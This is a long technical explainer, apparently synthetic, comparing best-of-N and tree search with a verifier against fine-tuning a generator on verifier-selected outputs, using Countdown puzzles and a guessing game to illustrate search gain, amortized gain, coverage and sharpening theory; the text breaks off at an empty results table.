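# Search with a verifier compared with training on its choices and testing without it

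## Comparing search with a verifier to training and testing without it

Many AI systems combine a generator, which proposes candidate answers, with a verifier, which scores or accepts them. For example, a language model writes several solutions to a problem and a program tests each one, or a game-playing network suggests moves and a search routine examines where they lead. The literature on games and reinforcement learning calls the generator the policy. There are two ways to get better answers from such a pair. The verifier can choose among the generator's candidates on every new problem, or it can choose only during training, so that the generator learns from the chosen candidates and is then used without the verifier.

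The two methods are worth comparing partly because they differ in how much computation they need, and partly because the comparison can suggest where an ability comes from. If the improvement survives the verifier's removal, the generator itself seems to have the ability. If the improvement disappears, the ability seems to have depended on the verifier. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about language models, which is whether search at the time of use is a new capability or one that further training can also reach. In some of the results they cite, trained models matched a verifier's pick from many candidates, but in others, on board games, search kept improving play at every stage of training.

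### The running example

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player gets a few whole numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 86, 28, 13 and 31 with target 96, and solves it with the chain 86 + 28 = 114, 31 − 13 = 18, 114 − 18 = 96. A generator is a model that reads the numbers and writes such a chain. Some of its chains will be wrong. For example, the arithmetic in 86 + 31 = 117, 117 − 28 = 89, 89 + 13 = 102 is correct, but the result is 102 instead of 96.

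A verifier for this puzzle is a short program. Under the rules in *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a chain may use only the four arithmetic operations, may not reuse a supplied number or use an unavailable intermediate result, may divide only when the result is a whole number, and must end on the target. Any chain that follows these rules is valid, even if it differs from the dataset's solution, so 86 + 28 = 114, 114 − 31 = 83, 83 + 13 = 96 also passes. The program is an exact checker by construction, but it contains no solutions or guidance on finding one.

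Most tasks have no checker that dependable, so a learned verifier takes its place. This is a model trained to estimate whether an answer is good, and it can be wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for school-level arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They drew 100 solutions per training problem from a generator, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Some solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning and were still marked right. A generator can also score its own answers, for example by the probability it assigns to each one.

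Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a verifier. The generator writes N candidates, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Tree search uses the verifier earlier, while chains are still incomplete. Each step of a Countdown chain leaves a new set of numbers, so the possible chains form a tree. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 paths for four numbers. After the step 86 × 28 = 2,408, for example, the remaining numbers 2,408, 13 and 31 can't make the target of 96. Best-of-N would still finish that chain, but a tree search that can estimate reasonably well how promising a partial chain is would drop it and return to a better one. This estimate usually comes from a learned model, because the exact checker can only judge complete chains. Xiang and colleagues see the difference as one of efficiency, since parallel sampling can in principle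 find whatever tree search finds. On the Game of 24, a similar puzzle, they put the efficiency gain at nearly fourfold.

Verifier-selected fine-tuning uses the verifier's verdicts to choose training data. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the basic method, which samples several answers to each training problem, discards those that fail the verifier, and trains the generator on the rest. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats this cycle several times on a language model's written reasoning. When search chooses the training examples and the cycle repeats, the method is usually called expert iteration. In all these cases the training examples come from the generator, whereas answers from a stronger teacher model would add knowledge from outside the generator and verifier.

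Such training aims to amortize search. The developer runs the search only during training and later gets comparable answers from a single attempt. This sacrifices some flexibility, because a verifier used at test time can be replaced at any time, while Dai and Du note that a generator tuned to the old verifier needs retraining.

### One sample and many samples

Pass@1 is the chance that one sample from the generator is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. If the generator solves a problem with chance p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). Pass@k for a set of problems is the average over the problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that pass@k is also the accuracy of best-of-k when an oracle picks the sample, so the two are equal with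 an exact checker. Best-of-k accuracy is generally lower when a learned verifier picks from the same candidates.

The shortfall can be large. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of them. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability out of 100 raised the score to 44.5%, while using the problems' unit tests to pick raised it to 77.5%. The same model generated the samples in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the selection method. The chance that a single sample is correct also varies widely between problems. For a related Codex model, it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three problems printed in the paper. By the formula above, four samples would solve the second problem a little over half the time, and 100 samples would solve the third about 39% of the time.

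Coverage is the probability a generator gives to good answers before any training on the verifier's choices. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define this precisely by comparing the model with a reference source of answers. Their coverage profile at N is the chance that an answer drawn from the reference is at least N times as probable under the reference as under the model, so smaller values are better. If the reference always wrote one particular chain for each Countdown puzzle, the profile at N = 100 would be the share of puzzles on which the model gives that chain a probability of 1% or less. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, which fits the fact that a verifier can only choose from what the generator writes.

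### The four conditions

A fair comparison needs accuracy on the same test problems in four conditions. The last column of the table holds invented figures for Countdown.

| Condition | Generator | Verifier in use at test | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | No | 20% |
| B | Base | Yes, best-of-4 | 59% |
| C | Fine-tuned | No | 50% |
| D | Fine-tuned | Yes, best-of-4 | 94% or 50% |

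Four measures follow from them:

- Search gain = B − A
- Amortized gain = C − A
- Retained share = (C − A) / (B − A)
- Residual gain = D − C

In the example, the base generator has a 20% chance of solving each puzzle. The chance that four independent chains all fail is 0.8^4, or 41%, so best-of-4 with the exact checker succeeds 59% of the time, a search gain of 39 points. The developer then fine-tunes the generator on the chains that passed, and it solves 50% of puzzles without the checker. The amortized gain is therefore 30 points, and the retained share is 30/39, or about 77%.

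The 77% figure is for N = 4. With 16 samples, the same base generator would reach 97%, and the share retained by the same tuned model would fall to 39%. With two samples, the retained share would be 188%. The share can exceed 100% because the target of training on passing chains is a generator whose chains all pass, which is a higher target than the pass rate of best-of-2 or best-of-4.

The choice of verifier moves the figure just as much. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on competition mathematics, and its accuracy with one sample went from 22% to 26%. The base model with a learned verifier choosing among 32 samples had scored 26.8%, which makes the retained share about 83%. An oracle choosing among 32 samples from that base model would have scored 60%, and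 against that standard the share is about a tenth. (The training method here was a form of reinforcement learning with best-of-32 in view, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they illustrate fine-tuning on winners.)

Condition D is needed even though the point of amortization is to run the generator alone, because a tuned model can reach 50% accuracy in very different ways. If it has a 50% chance on every puzzle, best-of-4 raises its accuracy to 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, and the residual gain is 44 points. If it always solves half the puzzles and never solves the rest, four attempts are no better than one, so D is 50% and the residual gain is zero. Conditions A, B and C are the same in both cases, and so is the retained share. With the verifier, the second model solves 50% of the puzzles, compared with 59% for the base generator with the same verifier. Training has improved the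 model's first attempt but narrowed the range of puzzles it can solve at all.

Something like this happens in practice. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions, accuracy with one guess rose almost throughout training, but accuracy with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to the model becoming overconfident and covering fewer possible solutions. Chow and colleagues found a smaller drop with ordinary reinforcement learning on code, where the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 61.6% to 59.8%.

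Feng and colleagues (2024) provide a full set of real figures for school-level word problems, which Xiang and colleagues reprint. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 41.4% alone and 51.9% with tree search under a learned value model. After a round of fine-tuning, it scored 47.9% alone and 54.1% with the same search and value model. The search gain is 10.5 points, the amortized gain 6.5, the retained share 62% and the residual gain 6.2. Feng and colleagues also retrained the value model, and the fine-tuned model scored 56.5% when searching with the new one. Using that figure for condition D would attribute to the old verifier 2.4 points that came from retraining it, so B and D need the same verifier.

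### What it could mean for knowledge to reside somewhere

On a simple reading of these measures, a gain that persists in condition C shows that the knowledge resides in the generator, which either had it already or learned it in training, and a gain that vanishes shows that it resides in the verifier. The later evidence tests both inferences, and both depend on what "resides in" means.

People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how much fine-tuning taught the generator, because they define knowledge differently. Under the strictest definition, a generator has the knowledge to solve a puzzle if it produces the right answer in one sample. Pass@1 measures this, and the base generator in the example scores 20%, so by this definition fine-tuning taught it to solve puzzles it used to fail. Under a looser definition, the generator only has to be able to reach the right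 answer in many samples. The base generator could already do this for nearly every puzzle, with a success rate of 97% in 16 attempts, so by this definition fine-tuning taught it little and only made its good chains more frequent.

A verifier may also recognize correct answers that the model doesn't generate. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The researchers asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activations to score the answers. If the samples didn't include the correct answer, the researchers added it manually. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000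 samples.

This result complicates the second reading. The classifier used the generator's own activations, so knowledge attributed to a judge may still be inside the generator. Best-of-N would also have missed these cases, because the right answer was never among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues got a 12% relative improvement by selecting among sampled answers, and estimate that a further 40% was out of reach for this reason. A search gain always requires a generator that sometimes writes the right answer and a judge that recognises it. The Countdown checker recognises every valid chain but cannot produce one. If a gain disappears when the checker is removed, the system has lost the information about which of the generator's chains was right. Concluding from this that the checker knew how to solve the puzzle requires further argument.

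### Why the test problems have to be new

All four accuracies should come from held-out prompts, meaning test problems on which the verifier selected no training data. Otherwise, memorisation can look like very successful amortization. For example, if a generator has a 20% chance of solving each puzzle and draws four samples per training puzzle, the checker finds a passing chain for 59% of the puzzles. If the generator only memorises those chains in fine-tuning, it keeps its 20% chance on the other puzzles. Tested alone on the training puzzles, it scores 67%, which gives a retained share of 121%. On new puzzles it scores 20%, and the retained share is zero.

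Training problems are also unrepresentative because, as Dai and Du note, problems the base generator never solves add nothing to the training set when a fixed number of samples per problem goes into the pool. Results on the training problems will therefore tend towards the pattern of the model that always solves some puzzles and never solves the rest, however well the tuned generator would do on new ones.

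How different test problems must be from training problems is partly a matter of judgement. For Countdown, *LightMTP* (2026) uses 500,000 training problems and two test sets of 10,000 problems. One test set excludes exact copies of training problems, and the other uses only targets from a 10% held out of training. The second is stricter, since the first could include a training problem with its numbers in a different order. Word problems are harder to separate by rule. When Cobbe and colleagues commissioned their dataset, they tried to avoid problems that share a template, so that a score on the thousand or so test problems would mean more. Chow and colleagues tested on two other collections of mathematics problems as well as the test problems of their main benchmark, and for code they trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

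## What selection by a verifier does to a generator's outputs

Best-of-N changes how often each answer is returned without changing the generator. A short formula gives the size of that change for any generator and any way of scoring answers. The formula also shows what selection cannot do, which matters when deciding whether an ability belongs to the generator or the verifier.

### The best-of-N distribution

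Suppose no two different answers get the same score. Let π(y) be the chance that the generator writes answer y in one attempt. Let p<(y) be the chance that one attempt scores lower than y, and p≤(y) the chance that it scores no higher than y, which includes writing y itself.

Best-of-N returns y when all N candidates score no higher than y and at least one of them is y. The chance that all N score no higher is p≤(y)^N. This includes the cases where all N score strictly lower, which have chance p<(y)^N and don't contain y. Subtracting them gives:

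best-of-N(y) = p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the same result as a product, with the generator's original probability in front:

best-of-N(y) = π(y) × p≤(y)^(N−1) × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1)), where q = p<(y) / p≤(y)

This form comes from considering each position at which y could first appear among the candidates. For y to be selected when it first appears at position i, the i − 1 candidates before it must score strictly lower, and the N − i after it must score no higher. The probability of this is p<(y)^(i−1) × π(y) × p≤(y)^(N−i). Summing these probabilities over i from 1 to N and taking out the common factors gives the product.

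The first factor after π(y) lowers the probability of answers that rank low among the generator's outputs. With N = 16, the factor is 0.9^15, or 0.21, for an answer that scores at least as high as 90% of attempts, and 0.5^15, or 0.00003, for an answer in the middle of the ranking.

The second factor lies between 1 and N and corrects for repeated candidates. If y is a rare answer near the top of the ranking, each draw is a separate chance to find it, and the factor is close to N. If y is common, several draws will often be copies of y, and extra copies don't help, so the factor is smaller. For the worst answer, the factor is exactly 1, because best-of-N returns that answer only when every draw produces it.

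Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy model with three possible outputs, which has chances of 30%, 60% and 10% of producing the worst, middle and best output. With N = 4 the formula gives:

| Output | Base chance | Ranking factor | Repetition factor | Best-of-4 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.027 | 1 | 0.8% |
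| Middle | 60% | 0.729 | 1.48 | 64.8% |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 3.44 | 34.4% |

The worst output becomes 37 times rarer, while the best becomes 3.4 times more common. Sessa and colleagues see this as a general feature of best-of-N, which reduces bad answers more strongly than it increases good ones.

Since the ranking factor is at most 1 and the repetition factor is at most N, best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance has at most a 16-in-a-million chance under best-of-16, however highly the verifier scores it. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, so selection can't enlarge the generator's support (the set of answers it has any chance of producing).

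### With an exact checker

An exact checker gives only two scores, so most candidates tie. If the generator passes with chance p, best-of-N returns a passing answer with chance 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for pass@k. When the system returns the first answer that passes, selection multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. With p = 20% and N = 4, each passing Countdown chain becomes 2.95 times as likely and each failing chain about half as likely.

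As N grows, the multiplier for passing chains approaches 1/p, which is 5 here. In the limit, the output distribution is what Dai and Du describe as the generator conditioned on being correct. Every answer is correct, and correct answers keep their relative frequencies, so a valid chain that was twice as common as another still is. A system that resamples until the checker accepts samples exactly from this distribution. It takes 1/p attempts on average, which is five for a puzzle with p = 20% and a hundred for one with p = 1%.

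The gain on a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N − p. This is zero when the generator always fails and also when it always succeeds. For N = 4 it peaks at 47 points, when p is about 37%, and for N = 16 it peaks at 78 points, when p is about 17%. Search gain over a whole test set therefore depends on how the generator's successes are spread over the problems. Three generators with the same single-attempt accuracy can respond very differently:

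| Chance of solving each puzzle | One attempt | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every puzzle | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| 39% on half, 1% on the other half | 20% | 45% | 57% |
| 100% on a fifth, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The equal spread always does best for a given average, because each further attempt at the same problem adds less than the one before. A search gain of 39, 25 or 0 points mostly reflects how many problems the generator solves sometimes but not reliably. It doesn't measure what the checker contributes, since the checker is identical in all three rows. The results for Codex-S suggest that its chance of success varied widely between problems. If its 37.7% chance had been the same on every programming problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them instead of 77.5%.

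### How far selection moves the outputs

The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-N from the base generator. This is the average, over the answers best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the base generator. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The average is easy to find when the generator almost never repeats itself. The multiplier for the returned answer is then N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of attempts that score no higher. Its logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N random draws, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is:

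log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive it as an exact value by assuming that outputs are continuous and that no two have the same score. Several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact for language models too. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound in general. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the chance of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

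The gap matters most when the generator has few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the question "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula gave a value well above the true one when N was about 20. Gui and colleagues acknowledge the gap but expect it to be tiny for long responses, because each one has a very low probability. The formula also overstates the shift for an exact checker. With p = 20%, best-of-16 shifts the outputs by 1.44 nats, and more sampling can't raise the total shift above log 5, or 1.61 nats.

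Another common measure is the win rate, which is how often the best-of-N answer outscores a single fresh answer from the base generator. If there are no ties, each of the N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N has an N/(N + 1) chance of winning. For N = 16 that is 16/17, or 94%. When ties are possible, Beirami and colleagues count each tie as half a win and prove that the win rate is at most N/(N + 1). For the Countdown generator with p = 20%, the best-of-16 win rate is 89%. It can't pass 90% however large N is, because the fresh answer is correct a fifth of the time and then at least ties.

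Gui and colleagues show that, at the same divergence, no other way of reweighting the generator's answers beats best-of-N's win rate by as much as one percentage point. But the verifier's own scores determine these wins. A verifier that gave every answer a fixed random score would produce the same 94% win rate and the same divergence of 1.84 nats. Both figures depend only on ranks, so they measure how strongly selection acts but not whether the verifier is right.

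### How much information the choices carry

The number of candidates limits how much the generator could learn from the verifier's choices. Suppose the generator writes N candidates without any access to the verifier, and the verifier then picks one. The candidates don't depend on the verifier, so it adds only the position of the winner, which carries at most log2 N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this as a lemma about choosing among finished training runs, where picking one of eight runs introduces at most three bits, and the same counting applies to answers. The limit is 2 bits with four candidates per prompt and 4 bits with 16. If the developer drops a prompt when no candidate passes, there is one more possible outcome and the limit is log2(N + 1).

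The limit is higher when the verifier marks every candidate. N pass-or-fail marks have 2^N possible patterns, so they carry up to N bits per prompt, or 16 bits for 16 candidates. They carry the full N bits only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a pass rate of 20% each mark carries about 0.72 bits on average, and at 1% it carries 0.08, because nearly all the marks are predictable failures. Richer feedback can exceed this limit. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of guessing a coin toss. Feedback of "match" or "miss" carries one bit, but a comment that the coin seems to favor tails can carry considerably more. Numerical scores can also carry more than a choice alone.

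These are small amounts. A developer who keeps one winner out of four on 500,000 training puzzles passes on at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. But a little information can still change behavior a great deal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The generator has already written both candidates, and the bit only identifies which one to use. Suppose a generator has two methods for Countdown, one that always works and one that never does, and picks between them at random, so it scores 50%. A single bit identifying the working method would raise its score to 100%, even on puzzles the verifier has never checked.

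The divergence needed to make every answer pass grows slowly as good answers become rarer. Moving a generator from a 20% pass rate to 100% takes a divergence of log2 5, or 2.3 bits per puzzle, and starting from one in a million takes about 20 bits. So a verifier can produce a large amortized gain while supplying very little information, as long as the generator could already write the good answers. The theory of sample complexity addresses the separate question of how many examples a generator needs before it can use that information on new problems.

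### What a perfect checker leaves out

An exact checker shows only whether an output is valid. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study what happens when users want something narrower than validity. They focus on machine-generated mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct but not that it is worth proving. As an illustration, they wrote a short script that produced a machine-verified equation whose mathematical content is 1 + 1 = 2, although it involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function.

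In Li and colleagues' model, the checker accepts every statement in a formal language, and the valuable statements are an unknown part of that language. The generator sees an endless stream of valuable examples and may also ask the checker about any statement. Its goal is breadth, which in the strictest version means that from some point on it can list every valuable statement it hasn't yet seen, and nothing else. Li and colleagues prove that when the possible targets, meaning the candidate sets of valuable statements, all lie within one formal language, a generator with a perfect checker can achieve breadth in exactly the cases where a generator without one can. The checker gives the same answers whichever target is the real one, so its answers can reveal only which formal language applies.

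The checker does help with another goal that Li and colleagues consider, in which a generator must eventually produce every unseen valuable statement and may also produce worthless ones, as long as everything it asserts is valid. With the checker, a generator can always do this by listing every valid statement, so its errors are worthless statements rather than false ones. Without the checker, no generator can succeed for some collections of targets.

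These theorems belong to a setting called language generation in the limit, which is very different from best-of-N on a test set. The generator has unlimited time and can be any function, even one that no computer could run, and an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The setting has no pass rates, so the theorems can't be used to predict search gain or amortized gain. They also don't make the Countdown checker less useful if every valid chain is equally good, because the valuable chains are then the same as the valid ones. They would matter if users wanted the most readable chain, because passing the checker doesn't show how readable a chain is.

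### Choosing step by step

Tree search applies the verifier many times within one answer. Beirami and colleagues analyze a simple version where the generator writes n candidates for the next block of text, a scorer keeps the best, and the generator continues from there. Their upper bound on the divergence is the best-of-n bound multiplied by the number of blocks. They explain that the method in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete answers, because every block multiplies the possible combinations. They also cite earlier work in which choosing block by block generally gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

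Selecting at each step has a moderate advantage over selecting among complete chains when the Countdown chain is short. Suppose each of the three steps has a 58.5% chance of keeping the puzzle solvable, so a whole chain succeeds 20% of the time, and suppose a judge can recognize a good step. Drawing four candidates for each step then succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 59% for drawing four complete chains. Both methods generate the same amount of text.

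Selecting at each step has a much larger advantage over selecting among complete answers when answers are long. If an answer needs 20 steps and each has a 50% chance of being right, a complete answer is right about once in a million attempts. Best-of-4 raises this to about four in a million. Choosing among four candidates at every step gives a 94% chance (1 − 0.5^4) of getting each step right and a 27.5% chance of getting all 20 right. A system would need to sample about 337,000 complete answers to match this. The limit on the information that selection can add also rises, from 2 bits for one choice among four to 40 bits for 20 such choices.

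The generator still wrote every step in the successful answer, so the rule about support holds for tree search as well as for best-of-N. But that rule excludes very little for language models. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every string some probability, including correct proofs of theorems that it would not produce in the lifetime of the universe. So although selection doesn't expand the set of possible answers, saying that it "adds nothing new" is misleading about the answers a system will produce in practice.

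The success rate in this example depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picks a wrong step 5% of the time when a right one is available, the rate falls from 27.5% to about 10%, unless the search can backtrack. Dai and Du show that the ideal score for a partial answer is the chance that the generator will complete it correctly. Sampling each step using these exact scores would produce the same distribution as resampling whole answers until one passed, but far faster. Computing the scores exactly is intractable, so practical systems estimate them, often with a model trained on the outcomes of many earlier attempts. Such a judge contains information from thousands of past verdicts, so removing it at test time removes much more than a pass-or-fail check.

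Repeated rounds of selection and training can extend what a generator can do in practice in a similar way. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-N to the outputs of best-of-N is equivalent to applying best-of-N² to the original generator. If a generator could learn to reproduce its own best-of-4 distribution perfectly in each round, ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,048,576, and the chance of a correct 20-step answer would rise from about one in a million to 63%. But the first round has to use actual samples, and with four attempts per problem, the developer would almost never have a correct 20-step answer to train on.

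## When trained weights can replace search, in theory

A search gain can disappear for three reasons when the checker is removed. The checker may have had information about each new problem that the prompt doesn't contain. The prompt may determine the answer, but the generator can't compute it in one attempt. Or the generator could have learned to give the answer but had too little training or too few examples. The accuracy figures can be identical in all three cases, as a simple guessing game shows.

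### Three versions of a guessing game

Each puzzle in the game has a secret ten-bit code, such as 0110100111, and a checker that accepts only that code. The generator starts out guessing at random, so each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Best-of-1,024 with the checker succeeds only 63% of the time, because random guesses can repeat and miss the code.

In the first version, the designer draws a fresh random code for every puzzle and gives it only to the checker. The prompt is just a puzzle number. The developer fine-tunes the generator on the codes that passed. The generator may memorize them, but they contain no information about new puzzles' codes. On new puzzles the generator is still right once in 1,024 attempts, so the search gain is 63 points and the retained share is zero. More training or a larger model wouldn't change this, because only the checker can supply information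 about a new puzzle's code, up to ten bits per puzzle.

In the second version, the prompt shows ten bits, and the code is the same ten bits with certain positions flipped. The positions are the same in every puzzle. An untrained generator that guesses at random still gets 63% from best-of-1,024, but one passing code is now enough to work out which positions to flip. If the generator learns this rule instead of memorizing a list of codes, it solves every new puzzle without the checker. The amortized gain is 99.9 points and the retained share is 158%. The generator did get this knowledge from the checker, but it needed only ten bits and had to learn them only once.

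Even a rule this simple can look impossible to learn if training is too short. With 100 training puzzles and four guesses at each, there is a 68% chance that no guess passes. The developer then has nothing to train on, and the generator's chance of passing stays at one in 1,024 per guess.

In the third version, the designer draws a fresh random code for every puzzle, as in the first, but the prompt shows the code scrambled by a cryptographic hash function. The function also takes a random string, which changes with each puzzle and appears in the prompt. Anyone can check a guess by scrambling it the same way and comparing the result with the prompt, but there is no known shortcut for working backwards to the code. The prompt therefore determines the answer, and the checker has no private information. Best-of-1,024 still succeeds 63% of the time, and a fine-tuned generator that answers immediately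 still solves about one puzzle in 1,024. A generator that could run the hash function in its written working could try every code and always succeed.

| Version | With best-of-1,024 | Fine-tuned, alone | What the generator lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random code | 63% | 0.1% | Information about the new code | A prompt that contains the information |
| Fixed flips, 400 training guesses | 63% | 0.1% in most runs | Training examples | More guesses in training |
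| Scrambled code | 63% | 0.1% | Computation before answering | Longer working |

A developer can partly tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. If more training data raises accuracy on held-out prompts, a shortage of data was at least part of the problem. If letting the generator work for longer raises it, the generator was short of computation. Missing information is harder to show by experiment, because a failure to learn could always mean that the developer hasn't tried hard enough. Sometimes the task itself shows whether information is missing. In Countdown, for example, the numbers and the target determine which chains are valid, so missing information can't explain a lost gain.

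### Improvement without outside information

A gain can also survive when the verifier has no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from their own judgments. A model's score for its own answer is called a self-reward, and the paper's theory uses the simplest one, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Sharpening means training the model to put most of its probability on the answers with the highest self-reward.

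A model that trains on its own outputs, chosen by its own scores, receives no information from outside. Huang and colleagues argue that it can still improve because the gain is computational. The weights already contain the information, but ordinary sampling doesn't bring it out reliably. This explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can't create information that wasn't already there.

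This is possible because scoring an answer is much easier than finding the best one. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with A and ends with a 6% answer. Best-of-5 with the self-reward returns the 40% answer 92% of the time, and a model trained on these picks would learn to start with B.

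The search can be far harder when answers are long. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard even for a simple kind of language model, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof builds a model whose most probable answer would solve max-cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They also show that a model doesn't have to be sharpened completely, because greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable answer once that answer has more than a 50% chance.

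The theory is about whether training can make the model produce the most probable answer. It doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct, so whether producing it improves accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

### How many samples sharpening needs

The cost depends on how often the base model already produces its most probable answer. If y* is that answer and π(y*|x) is the model's chance of giving it to prompt x, the coverage coefficient is:

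C = E[1/π(y*|x)]

The expectation is over prompts, and 1/π(y*|x) is the average number of samples needed to see y* once. If the model has a 20% chance of producing y* on every prompt, C is 5. If the chance is 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, C is 501, and the hard prompts account for nearly all of it.

Huang and colleagues count the samples that a learner needs if it can draw n prompts, sample N answers to each, and see the model's probability for each answer. They prove that for some classes of models, any such method needs a total of at least

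m = n × N ≥ constant × C log|Π| / (ε² (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of models in the class and ε is the share of prompts on which the result may fail. The proof uses a model that has an obvious answer to most prompts. On a small share of prompts it has many answers that are almost equally likely, except for one that is about twice as likely as the others, and the winner on one prompt is unrelated to the winner on the next. This resembles the game with fresh random codes, except that the codes are hidden in the model's own probabilities and the learner can meet the same prompt more than once.

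Fine-tuning on best-of-N picks comes close to this limit. Suppose the goal is for the tuned model to give y* at least 1 − δ of the time. The share of prompts on which it falls short is, up to constant factors, at most

log(|Π|/ρ) / (δn) + C/N*

where ρ is the chance that the guarantee itself fails, and N is N* multiplied by log(2/δ). More training prompts reduce the first term and more samples per prompt reduce the second, so a developer can't make up for a shortage of one by adding more of the other. Ignoring constants, bringing the second term down to 5% takes an N* of 100 when C is 5, and about 10,000 when C is 501. Halving ε means doubling both n and N, which takes four times as many samples in total. A version that stops sampling early on prompts where the model is confident reduces this to about twice as many.

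The guarantee assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the best-of-N distribution. Huang and colleagues give an example with two-token answers where this assumption is false. The model's internal features are the same for two first tokens, so it always gives both the same probability, which can't be more than 50%. Its most probable answer starts with one of these tokens. If the model already gives that answer nearly half the time, best-of-4 raises the rate to about 94%, but training can't raise it above 50%, however much data the developer collects. The search gain is about 44 points, and the amortized gain is close to zero.

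This is a small example of a generator that can't carry out the required computation. For larger models, Huang and colleagues cite earlier results that serial computation, such as a long chain of written reasoning, can't in general be absorbed into a model's weights. They point out that best-of-N draws its samples in parallel, so the requirements for absorbing it are different.

### When the learner can explore

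Best-of-N is limited to the base model's own samples, but reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this limit. Huang and colleagues analyze XPO, which trains a model to increase its self-reward and adds a bonus for exploring new answers. The number of samples XPO needs depends on how well the scores of some answers predict the scores of others, rather than on C.

In linear softmax models, a weighted sum of d known features determines how likely each answer is. A learner that sees the scores of enough different answers can estimate the weights and work out which answer is best, even if the base model would almost never have written it. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially in d, whereas fine-tuning on best-of-N picks can need exponentially many. The lower bound still holds because it concerns the worst class of models, where the scores of some answers are little help in predicting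 the scores of others.

The result needs strong assumptions. The best answer must be more probable than every other answer by a fixed factor, and the learner must be able to request scores for answers it chooses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear example is stylized, since anyone who knew the base model's weights could calculate the sharpened model directly. Exploration also needs informative scores. It would achieve almost nothing in the game with fresh random codes, because the checker rejects every wrong guess in the same way, so each rejection rules out only the code that was guessed.

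### Tests of sharpening on language models

Huang and colleagues first tested the self-reward without training. They ran seven language models on six sets of questions and picked the most probable of 50 sampled answers to each question. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every pairing of model and question set. It also beat greedy decoding on every set for at least one model. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

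In some cases, accuracy fell as N increased, for two reasons. Sometimes the base model did poorly on the task, so its probabilities were a bad guide to correctness. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so the self-reward can favor short answers that leave out useful working. This happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on GSM8K, the school-level word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected.

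They then fine-tuned two models on their own picks. For each prompt, they sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable one for training. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy of the tuned model with a single sample over the base model with greedy decoding.

| Model | Questions | Lift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
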